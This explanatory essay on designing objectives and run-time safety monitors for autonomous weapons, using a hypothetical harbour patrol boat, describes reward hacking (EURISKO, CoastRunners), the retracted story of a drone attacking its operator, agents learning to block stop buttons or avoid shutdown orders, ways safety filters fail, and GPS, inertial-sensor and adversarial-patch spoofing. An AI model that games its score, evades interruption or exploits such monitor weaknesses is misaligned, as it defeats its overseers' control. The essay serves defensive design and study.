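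The evidence for this is one sentence by Lenat, the program's author. He does not say there whether such a ship took part in the tournament or ever sank itself in play. His description of the 1982 fleet mentions very fast, unarmoured ships and one with massive firepower and almost no defence, but not self-destruction. Johnson, who interviewed him, doesn't mention it either. Some people who have read the published rules dispute the story because, they say, a ship could fire only on the enemy. Later retellings, in which every damaged ship sank itself and the tactic won the tournament, go well beyond what Lenat wrote in 1983.

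Other loopholes are better documented. In the game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and carried 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship. Lenat calls such finds unrealistic loopholes in the rules that had little to do with real naval design. EURISKO also produced a loophole in its own bookkeeping. Johnson describes a rule of thumb that searched for the most highly valued new concepts and entered its own name as their creator, so its recorded worth kept rising although it did nothing useful.

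Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time, removed rules he thought bad, and credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win. He left the loopholes in because they helped him win the tournament. A navy would instead have to check whether the winning behaviour would be acceptable in a real harbour. EURISKO is good evidence that a thorough search will find whatever the rules don't forbid. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, since it didn't use one.

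### Simulated dogfights and a drone that never flew

Reinforcement learning has produced similar results. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a network to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. Instead, the network drove its boat around a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The network damaged its own craft, though only in a game, because the score did not count damage against it.

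A military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. An agent that Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat with guns. It relied heavily on head-on attacks, flying straight at the other aircraft and firing at close range. Air Force training rules restrict such attacks because the aircraft may collide. The agent received the opponent's exact position, which real sensors would not provide.

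The trials show an agent accepting a risk that human pilots train to avoid, but not one attacking its own side. Accepting that risk may not have been a mistake. If the aircraft has no one aboard and the enemy is about to bomb a city, a commander might accept the risk of a collision. With a pilot aboard, or in a training flight against a friendly aircraft, the same attack would be reckless. Designers have to build this distinction into the score, because nothing in a simulator where every aircraft is replaceable would create it.

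The most widely repeated story of a weapon turning on its own side describes a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. According to Hamilton, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers subtracted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

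On 2 June the society added a correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said he had described a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody would need to run the experiment to see this. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reports that Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation.

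The story's plausibility depends on details it leaves out. If the drone needed a "yes" before each attack, killing the operator would have gained it nothing, since a dead operator can't approve the next target. The story makes sense only if the drone could attack unless it heard a "no", and if the simulator let it fire at the operator and the tower without permission. The War Zone asks why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could have ruled it out, for example with a geographical limit on where the drone may fire. The designers could also make a simple change to the scoring and award points for destroying a missile site only after explicit approval. Attacking the operator or the tower would then remove the drone's only source of points.

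More recent writing on autonomous weapons has added warnings but little evidence. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a system that is rewarded for reducing gunfire noise and therefore attacks construction sites and fireworks. They also describe a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" that disregards a recall. These scenarios are useful to a designer checking a score, but they are not experiments. The paper also states that AI "resists shutdown", but it cites a theoretical paper from 2015, so the statement is not a finding about existing weapons.

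### Why a score can reward avoiding a stop order

Hamilton's thought experiment rests on a real result in reinforcement learning. A machine that earns points by working earns fewer when someone stops it, so training can favour whatever makes stops less frequent. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how this could begin by accident. A robot that is still learning tries random actions, and one of them happens to block the way to its stop button. That run lasts longer and earns more, so the learning algorithm makes the blocking action more likely, even if the robot has no information about the button.

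The boat in the harbour can also learn to avoid stop orders without any attack on the operator. Suppose c is zero, operators halt 30% of chases, and each halt loses the boat the 6 points it would have earned by shadowing. The average loss is 1.8 points per chase. If a route behind the breakwater puts the boat in a radio shadow, where no stop order arrives, and the detour loses only 1 point, training will favour the detour. An engineer looking at the tracks would see that the boat tends to keep to the breakwater side of the channel, for no obvious reason.

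Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley analysed when a machine has the opposite incentive. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain which actions do. If U is the benefit of acting, then acting at once is worth the average of U. If the person always stops the robot when U is negative and never otherwise, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm.

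Suppose the boat's software estimates an 80% chance that a contact is an intruder and a 20% chance that it is a friendly launch. Stopping an intruder earns 10 points and attacking a friendly launch loses 30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points on average. Waiting for an operator who always recognises the launch is worth 8, because the operator stops the boat only when the contact is friendly. The boat therefore scores 6 points more on average by leaving the decision to the operator.

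This result depends on three assumptions. First, the operator has to judge well. If the operator makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6 points in the example, which is still better than acting. Second, the software has to be uncertain enough. If it puts the chance of an intruder at 99%, acting is worth 9.6 points and waiting for an operator with that 10% error rate is worth only about 8.9, so an overconfident recognition network can remove the reason to defer. Third, the software must treat the operator's order as information about what its goal should be. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this, because the scoring rule is fixed before training starts. If that rule gives 10 points for any vessel the boat turns back, friendly or not, acting scores 10 and waiting scores 8.

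Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took another approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They did not try to give the machine a reason to welcome a stop. They asked whether it could learn as if nobody ever interrupted it, and defined an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it ends up learning. Some methods already meet this definition. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future points that follow from taking action a in situation s, and after each step it makes the correction

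Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts later points. Because of the "max", the method values the next situation by the best action available there, even if an operator then forces the boat to do something else. A forced halt therefore doesn't lower the estimate for the chase that led up to it. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the boat actually took, forced or not, so it can learn to avoid places where operators tend to intervene. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to change Sarsa so that it doesn't learn this avoidance.

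Their proof assumes that the agent has unlimited experience and keeps trying every action in every situation. To allow this, the interruptions must sometimes fail at first, and their reliability may rise towards 100% only slowly. Riedl and Harrison object that engineers have to find a slow enough schedule by trial and error, which limits the method's use. No navy would accept a weapon whose stop button sometimes fails on purpose in a real harbour, so that part of the training has to take place in a simulator.

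Freezing the network before use avoids some of this trouble. Riedl and Harrison trained an agent in a small grid of cells, where it earned 10 points per step in a goal cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a stop button, which the agent could disable by going to the button's cell. After training without interruptions, the agent scored 9,967 points in a run of 1,000 steps. When the person pressed the button only after training, the agent's score fell to 5,655, but it did not disable the button because it had never learned that the button lowered its score.

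A boat trained in a simulator without stop orders, with its network frozen after training, would not have learned to evade them, but it would also have had no practice in obeying them. If the stop order is just another input to the network, the boat may ignore it. If the order directly cuts the engine and locks the gun, the boat doesn't need that practice, and training without stop orders is the simpler choice.

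### Comparing the remedies

Designers have four main ways to repair an objective, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

A loss penalty is the simplest option, because it changes one number and leaves the training method alone. It also makes the value of a boat explicit. At c = 3.2 the navy values a boat at about a third of a stopped intruder, and at c = 120 it values a boat at twelve stopped intruders. A commander who knows nothing about neural networks can judge whether that is right. But a penalty covers only the harms that the designers thought of, and a single number has to apply in situations with very different stakes. If the penalty were enormous, the boats would stay in port, because every trip out of the harbour carries some risk.

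With constrained optimisation, the designers set a limit on losses instead of a penalty for them. Training looks for the controller with the highest task score among those that lose a boat in no more than, say, 5% of encounters. A common method adjusts the penalty c automatically, raising it while losses are above the limit and lowering it when they are below. In the harbour, a 5% limit produces shadowing every time. Commanders usually find a limit easier to state than a penalty, and training can find a new penalty if the simulator changes.

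However, a controller trained under a limit on average losses can use up the whole allowance, even though the designers may have meant it as a safety margin. If the navy allows losses in 10% of encounters, the highest-scoring controller shadows most intruders and rams about one in nineteen, which brings losses to exactly 10%. The penalty per loss then settles at about 3.2, where ramming and shadowing score the same. With a 2% limit, the boats would shadow 40% of intruders and ignore the rest, and the penalty would settle at 120. The designers also need a separate limit for each kind of harm. Otherwise, a controller could lose fewer boats and use the remaining allowance to harm the pilot launch.

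Hard constraints rule out an action altogether, however many points it would earn. The software can block any course that would bring the boat within 30 metres of another vessel, or lock the gun whenever it points towards the launch, both in training and in use. This suits harm that the navy would never accept to stop an intruder, above all harm to people on its own side. Engineers usually enforce such limits in code outside the network, so that they apply whatever the network's weights are.

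A hard constraint rules out only what its wording covers. A boat that may not touch another vessel can still drive an intruder into the ferry's path. A ban on firing at friendly vessels depends on recognising them, so it would not have protected a launch that the software had labelled an intruder. A ban on firing into the channel while the ferry is due does not depend on recognising vessels, but it also protects a real intruder there. Constraints based on place and time are cruder than those based on identity, and often more dependable for that reason.

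Making interruption neutral prevents the objective from working against the stop order, but it does not discourage ramming. The obvious way to make interruption neutral is to give back the points the boat loses by being stopped, but Riedl and Harrison explain why this is difficult. If the boat loses 6 points from a halt and gets 5 back, it still scores higher by avoiding the halt. If it gets 7 back, training favours behaviour that gets it halted, such as swerving towards a ferry. The right amount also varies with the situation.

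Their own proposal is to switch the network into a simulation. When the operator presses the button, the network receives sensor readings from a virtual copy of its surroundings and its commands go to a virtual boat, while the operator steers the real one. The network keeps earning points, so it has nothing to learn about the button. To return control, a frozen copy of the network steers the real boat back to a position where it earns the highest reward seen so far, before the learning version takes over again. Otherwise the learning version would associate the interruption with the reward lost on the journey back.

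The simulation has to match reality closely, because the network can still learn to avoid the button if the virtual task is harder than the real one, or to seek it if the virtual task is easier. Riedl and Harrison tested the idea in grid worlds, which are much simpler than a harbour in fog. On a weapon, the method would also create a channel for feeding the controller false sensor readings, which an enemy who gained access could use too. The benefit is small for boats with frozen weights and a stop order that bypasses the network, but it would be greater for a system that has to keep learning in service.

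These remedies work best in combination. For the harbour boats, designers could sensibly set hard constraints around crewed vessels, limit the loss of boats, and award points for stopping an intruder only where the boat had approval to act. Before the boats went to sea, the designers would search for gaps in the scoring by training a controller on it and examining the highest-scoring runs. Lenat's loopholes and the burning boat in CoastRunners were easy to see once someone watched the winning runs.

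### Weapons that are supposed to be lost

One objection is that many weapons are meant to be destroyed in use. A missile that avoided hitting its target to preserve itself would be useless, and one-way attack drones are cheap because they are not built to return. If the harbour boats cost little and an intruder might carry a tonne of explosives, the navy might want the boats to ram it.

The objection is correct about the boat, and the calculation allows for it. If stopping an intruder is worth V points, ramming beats shadowing whenever c is below about 0.32V. When the intruder is heading for a ferry with 300 passengers, V might be 1,000 instead of 10, and ramming would be right even if the penalty for losing a boat were 300 points. A low penalty is a mistake only if it doesn't match what the commander would accept. The real fault in the original score may be that it gives 10 points for stopping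 any intruder, whether that is someone carrying a bomb or a lost jet-skier.

An expendable drone may still fly over its own side's infantry, and a score that sets the drone's value near zero doesn't account for harm to those soldiers. Designers need to penalize or forbid harm to nearby friendly forces separately. They also need to be careful about reusing a network. A controller that learned to ram while steering a cheap boat would also ram when steering a larger vessel with a crew, unless the designers changed the score and retrained it.

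The commander also has to decide when to sacrifice a boat. If the objective scores ramming highly for each of the six boats, all six could be gone after the first six intruders, or after six harmless decoys that an enemy sent to use them up. Requiring the operator's approval for each ramming would prevent that, but it can create another problem. If ramming scores well once the operator approves it, training may favour manoeuvres that make approval more likely, such as chasing a contact until it speeds up and looks hostile. The navy can avoid this by leaving ramming out of the training objective. The network would then only shadow, and an operator who decided to sacrifice a boat would start a separate, hand-written ramming routine.

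## Limiting the network with a simpler controller

Run-time assurance means enforcing hard limits in code outside the network. A simple monitor program checks every action that the main, learned controller proposes. If the action would take the vehicle past the point where it could still get back to safety, a backup controller takes over. The designers then have to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, which is much easier than proving anything about a network with 82,436 weights. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an introduction to the method, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that designers don't have to repeat this proof when the main controller changes. That would help a navy that retrains its boats' controllers every few weeks, but they warn that designers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

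### One step of the check

Suppose no armed boat may cross a certain line in the harbour, because ferries berth behind it. Ten times a second, the learned controller proposes a throttle and rudder setting. The monitor uses a short formula for the boat's motion to predict where the boat would be a tenth of a second later if it carried out the proposal. From that position and speed, it calculates whether the backup controller, which brakes as hard as it can, could still stop the boat before the line. If it could, the boat carries out the proposal; otherwise, it carries out the backup's command.

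The monitor has to keep the boat in what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, the positions and speeds from which the backup can still prevent a violation. Checking only that the boat is on the permitted side of the line would not be enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time.

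### How far from the line the backup must act

The braking distance is again v²/(2a), for speed v and braking rate a. At a speed of 15 metres per second and a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared, that is 225/3, or 75 metres. The earlier test of the stop order assumed braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, but a monitor has to allow for the weakest braking the boat might have, such as with full fuel tanks and the tide behind it.

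The boat also keeps moving while the command reaches the engine and the propeller reverses. A delay of two seconds adds 30 metres. If the instruments can misplace the boat by 30 metres, the line may be 30 metres closer than it appears, which adds 30 more. The backup must therefore act when the instruments show the boat 135 metres from the line. In general, with a delay of t seconds and a position error of up to e metres, the distance is

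d = v²/(2a) + vt + e.

In a harbour mouth 400 metres wide, with a forbidden line along each side, the formula gives these results:

| Speed towards a line | Braking | Delay | Position error | Backup acts at | Strip in the middle where that speed is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 75 m | 30 m | 30 m | 135 m | 130 m |
| 10 m/s | 33 m | 20 m | 30 m | 83 m | 233 m |
| 5 m/s | 8 m | 10 m | 30 m | 48 m | 303 m |

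Slowing from 15 to 10 metres a second widens the strip by about 100 metres, compared with only 50 metres for cutting the position error from 30 metres to 5.

### Switching to a backup, or bending the command

A simplex architecture switches between an unproven controller and a simple, safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous.

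The designers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional version the backup stays in charge for good, so a harbour boat's patrol would end at the first intervention. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control once the system is safe and stable. If it did so too early, a network still steering for the line would trigger the backup again a moment later, and the boat would jerk between full throttle and full braking. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it wears out machinery. A latched monitor prevents it by keeping the backup in charge until the boat meets a separate condition, such as turning away from the line or receiving an operator's release.

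A control barrier function can avoid the abrupt switch. It is a formula, h(x), for the safety margin in state x, which is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a boat whose instruments show it d metres from the line, approaching at v metres a second, the designers could use

h = d − 30 − 2v − v²/3,

which is zero at 135 metres and full speed. The monitor accepts an action u only if

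ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that action, and α is a positive number the designers choose. The margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to what is left of it, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. If the proposed action fails the test, the monitor substitutes the closest action that passes. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) surveys the method and its uses in several kinds of robot.

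With α at 0.5 per second, a boat heading for the line at 15 metres a second may hold its speed until it is 165 metres away. If it were still at full speed, it would have to brake at 0.6 metres per second squared or more at 150 metres, and at 1.25 or more at 135 metres. The monitor intervenes 30 metres earlier than a simplex switch would, and more gently. The braking it requires always stays below 1.5 metres per second squared, so the boat can comply. The guarantee would fail if the formula sometimes required 3, because the boat could not brake that hard.

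### The system that pulls fighters up

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance since 2014 to stop fighters from flying into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would meet the ground or a buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

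Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was radioing him for the third time when the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In December 2026 the manufacturer credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, but this undated web page refers to 2020 as the future, so the public tally may be years old. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Nobody can check this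 developer's claim against a list of saves, because the list leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, the US Navy was confident enough in the system to choose it for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

A person was the main controller in all these aircraft. The saves are good evidence that a simple monitor can wait until the last moment and still act in time. But pilots seldom fly at the ground, whereas a learned controller may push against a limit continually if its objective rewards crossing it.

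### Which friendly units a monitor can protect

The line in front of the ferry berths is a geofence, a boundary on a map that software prevents the vehicle from crossing. An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. On a harbour boat, a weapon interlock could connect the firing circuit only when the boat is inside its patrol area, the patrol's end time has not passed, the operator has approved the target and the gun points away from every protected zone. It is easier to build than a geofence, because a geofence has to allow for the distance the boat needs to stop.

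Suppose the pilot launch regularly reports its position and is 300 metres away. The boat's estimate of its own position may be off by 30 metres and the launch's by 10, and the launch extends up to 10 metres from the point it reports. The interlock should then block any shot that would pass within 50 metres of that point, which rules out about 10 degrees on either side of it. If the last report is ten seconds old and the launch can travel at 10 metres a second, the radius grows to 150 metres and the blocked angle to 30 degrees on either side.

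Keeping a minimum distance from a moving vessel takes more room than stopping short of a fixed line. A boat at full speed needs twelve seconds to stop, including the delay, and in that time the launch could come 120 metres closer. The backup would have to act at 255 metres just to stop the boat before the two met, and the launch could still run into it after that.

| Protection | What the monitor must know | Can a simple monitor provide it? |
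|---|---|---|
| Staying away from the ferry berths | The boat's position and speed, and the chart | Yes |
| Keeping a minimum distance from the pilot launch | Also the launch's position and top speed | Yes, while its reports are recent |
| Not firing towards the launch | Both positions and the direction of the gun | Yes, while its reports are recent |
| Keeping a minimum distance from every vessel | The position of each radar contact | Yes, for vessels the radar detects |
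| Recognising an unknown vessel as friendly | Whose vessel it is | No |

The last protection would depend on a recognition network, and the monitor would repeat that network's mistakes. Designers can avoid this by having the interlock treat every unidentified vessel as friendly until an operator decides otherwise, though this gives a real intruder more time. A zone around a known position works only if someone enters the position into the system. In 1994 one controller knew that the two Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not.

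### What the guarantee rests on

The proof assumes a correct model of the vehicle. If weed around the propeller cuts the boat's braking to 1 metre per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres to stop instead of 75. With the two-second delay it travels 142.5 metres, so if the backup acts 135 metres from the line, the boat stops 7.5 metres past it, even with a perfect position fix. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, traced small breaches of a g-force limit in flight tests to a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

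The monitor also needs trustworthy position data. False satellite signals that shift the apparent position by half a metre a second would use up the 30-metre allowance in one minute. Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated such errors in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* and found that a barrier-function filter on the drones' actions made almost no difference to safety. AFRL acknowledges that Auto GCAS also depends on GPS, as well as a terrain database. In January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16V that did not yet have the system. Huang Yang-te, a former instructor pilot, cautioned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the loss on the system's absence, because it cannot work if the mission computer that feeds it has failed.

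Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a false attitude reading could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. The pilot then flies without its protection. An uncrewed boat has no pilot, so shutting off its monitor would leave the network unsupervised. It would be safer for the boat to stop at the first sign of a fault, while its last good position is still roughly right.

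Finally, the backup itself has to be safe. A boat that stops and cuts its engine in a tidal current of 1 metre a second drifts 30 metres in half a minute, so the backup must hold the boat in position. It must also avoid stopping the boat in front of a ferry. Aircraft that cannot stop in the air need a different safe manoeuvre, such as flying in a holding circle. The backup also needs enough power left to make its correction, so the monitor in *Learning When to Act* (2026) takes over before the correction would exceed what the motors can deliver.

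If designers cannot prove in advance that a backup controller is safe, they can check each of its plans during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace the proof. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed the checks. The checks still depend on the vehicle model and the position data.

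Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. If separate monitors deal with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying into the forbidden zone. A single monitor that considers both limits can choose a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

### Learned controllers under supervision

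The published trial closest to the harbour example took place on a river. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) sent up to eight uncrewed boats to rescue simulated swimmers. Small neural networks proposed speeds and headings, and hand-written routines for right of way and the edge of the area also influenced each decision. A barrier-function filter then overrode commands that would have brought two boats within 13 metres of each other. Because each boat had no information about what the others would do, the filter allowed for any of them turning hard towards it at full speed.

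Gonzalez and colleagues report that the boats avoided collisions while rescuing swimmers effectively, but the speeds selected for them were no more than 3 metres a second. At the same braking rate, a boat travelling at 15 metres a second needs 25 times the distance to stop as one travelling at 3, so a controller making the same worst-case assumption would stop fast boats much more often.

Experiments with flying robots have produced similar evidence. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a barrier-function filter changed the learned controller's command in 13.06% of control steps in complex simulated scenes. At ten steps a second, that would be more than one correction a second, so the filter was regularly helping to control the flight. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a real quadrotor whose filter simulated backup manoeuvres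 1.5 seconds ahead to avoid up to 12 moving obstacles. The obstacles were virtual and a computer supplied their positions, so the flights did not test what happens when a sensor gets an obstacle's position wrong.

*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses a cruder limit. In simulated recoveries of an F-18 from loss of control, a filter capped how far and how fast the control surfaces could move. Such caps keep individual commands within bounds, but they don't control where the vehicle goes, so a boat could still cross the ferry line using only moderate rudder and throttle.

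### When the monitor steps in too often

The allowances that make a monitor safe also make it stop boats early. With an accurate position fix and the braking and delay assumed in the stop-order test, a boat needs 52.5 metres to stop, so a backup that acts at 135 metres halts it more than 80 metres short of the line, leaving a gap that an intruder could use. An intruder who knew that the boats stay away from every vessel could also steer straight at them to make them brake, or shelter beside the pilot launch, where the boats are not allowed to fire.

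Adding a safety filter to a network only after training can stop the mission. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) compares a drone trained with a filter to one whose network received it only after training. In a maze, the first braked for a turn and reached its goal, while the second stopped before the goal. However, the first drone hit the far wall when the experimenters bypassed its filter. A network trained with a filter may come to rely on it, which makes a filter failure more dangerous.

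Training can also reduce unnecessary interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots competing against an opponent keep the same filter on in training and in use, and they learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. But that filter relies on a learned estimate of danger and a learned fallback, so it lacks much of the simplicity that makes a monitor easy to check. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), drones train with a filter and then fly without one. On an armed boat, this would remove the only part that engineers could verify separately from the network.

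People may switch off a monitor that interrupts them. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

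Letting the operator overrule the backup is also risky. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, describes a test team that first gave pilots full power to override the ground-avoidance system. The team found that an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. On the harbour boats, the operator could safely have a button that starts the backup at any time. A button that turns the monitor off is riskier, because a forged order could do the same, so the boats should accept that change only in port, from someone on board.

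## Guarding against deceived sensors

The monitor that keeps a boat away from the ferry berths relies on the boat's estimate of its own position, as do the learned controller and the operator's display. An enemy who falsifies that estimate gives all three the wrong position. Suppose the operator orders a boat to hold its place in the middle of the harbour mouth while false satellite signals slowly shift its apparent position eastward. The boat steers west to correct an error that doesn't exist, and leaves a gap for an intruder. It is still following its order and would also obey an order to stop, but the display shows it in position, so the operator has no reason to send one.

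Checks against forged orders don't help here, because every order was genuine. The boat has to test its readings.

### False positions

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach a receiver, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. In June 2017, receivers on at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk placed the ships at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. A crew will almost certainly notice an error that large, but may mistake a gradual one for the effect of an ordinary current. In a 2012 field test in New Mexico, a University of Texas team that included Andrew Kerns used false GPS signals to make a hovering helicopter drone descend.

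An inertial measurement unit senses a vehicle's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, which makes it a natural check on satellite positions. Kim, Kara and colleagues, in *Insights on Using Deep Learning to Spoof Inertial Measurement Units*, examined whether an attacker could falsify its readings as well. A drone's flight software uses the inertial readings to predict where the drone should be, then compares the prediction with the next satellite or air-pressure reading. Engineers call the difference the innovation:

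r = y − h(x̂),

where x̂ is the predicted state, h(x̂) is the reading the software expects and y is the reading it gets. If r exceeds a threshold, an alarm sounds and the software overrides the current command. Kim and colleagues trained a network to supply false inertial readings that push the drone off its path while keeping r below the threshold.

The tests were all simulations of a drone hovering, moving sideways or changing height, and no success rate was reported. Some of the networks became unstable and produced absurdly large values. The attacker also has to alter readings inside the drone, know when each sensor sends a reading, and supply 250 false values a second.

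The analysis of what limits the attack is more useful to a defender. Each true satellite reading pulls the estimate back toward the truth, so false inertial readings alone make the drone swing around its planned path without leaving it for good. The longer the gap between satellite readings, the further the drone strays, and with no satellite readings the attacker would control its movement. Jamming the satellite signal therefore also removes the check on the inertial sensor. A boat that loses its satellite fix needs another independent source of position, such as radar distances to fixed marks on shore.

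### Where to set the alarm

Suppose each boat compares its satellite position once a second with a position calculated from those shore marks. With no enemy present, the difference is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. An alarm set to sound at a difference of 30 metres, or three standard deviations, gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks, or about ten times an hour. An alarm set at 50 metres gives one about every 485 hours.

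| Alarm at | False alarms per boat | Average time to notice a constant 20-metre error | Chance of an alarm before a drift of half a metre a second reaches 25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 164 an hour | 2 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| 30 m | 10 an hour | 6 seconds | 99% |
| 40 m | One every 4.4 hours | 44 seconds | 47% |
| 50 m | One every 20 days | 12 minutes | 4% |

The last column shows whether each alarm meets the requirement set earlier for the harbour boats, that it must sound before false signals have shifted a boat by 25 metres. The 30-metre alarm nearly always meets it, while the 50-metre alarm nearly always fails. The 50-metre alarm also lets through errors larger than the 30 metres that the monitor allows for when it calculates how early to brake.

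But at ten false alarms an hour, a boat that halts for 30 seconds each time loses five minutes of every hour, and a group of six is half a boat short on average. The operator gets nearly one alarm a minute from the group and will soon start dismissing them. An enemy could also set off alarms on purpose to keep the boats standing still. Alarms would disrupt the group less if they only slowed the boat and widened its safety margins until the two positions agreed again.

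Averaging can improve this trade-off. The mean of ten successive differences has a standard deviation of only 3.2 metres. An alarm set at 16 metres and checked every ten seconds would therefore give a false alarm about once in nine months and still catch the drift in time in over 99% of cases. This assumes that each second's error is independent of the last. Satellite errors, such as those from reflections off buildings, can persist for minutes, and averaging then helps much less. Engineers would have to measure the errors in the actual harbour before choosing a threshold.

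The reference also has to be independent of the signal being tested. Suppose the boat compares each satellite reading with its own running estimate, then corrects that estimate by a tenth of any difference. If the satellite signal falsely drifts by half a metre a second, the estimate follows it and the difference settles at 5 metres. No alarm in the table would reliably respond to that difference, however far off course the boat went.

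A strict check can also reject genuine signals. If jamming forces a boat to navigate by its inertial unit for ten minutes, its position estimate may be 60 metres off when the real signal returns. The correct position then looks like an attack, and the boat rejects it. Engineers call this a false rejection, and they call accepting a forged reading a false acceptance. Moving the check's threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Reducing both requires better information, such as another independent position source.

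### Patches, projections and decoys

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a network that recognises objects in camera images miss an object or report a false one, although a person sees only a colourful sticker. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined how well such methods would hide something from a military search. It began with a small network that labelled 73% of simple test images correctly. When an attacker with an exact copy of the network could change every pixel, accuracy fell to 8%. An attacker who had neither the network's design nor its training images still cut accuracy to 18%, so secrecy gave little protection in this test.

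The RAND team filmed a Jeep driving through high desert from a drone at up to 400 feet, and designed patches with full knowledge of the three detection networks they were meant to fool. Patches added to the images by software cut detection almost to zero, but printed ones disrupted it only while the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against an aircraft at a realistic distance.

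They also calculate that a patch that hid a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames would still expose it every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. This assumes that the frames are independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could go undetected for much longer.

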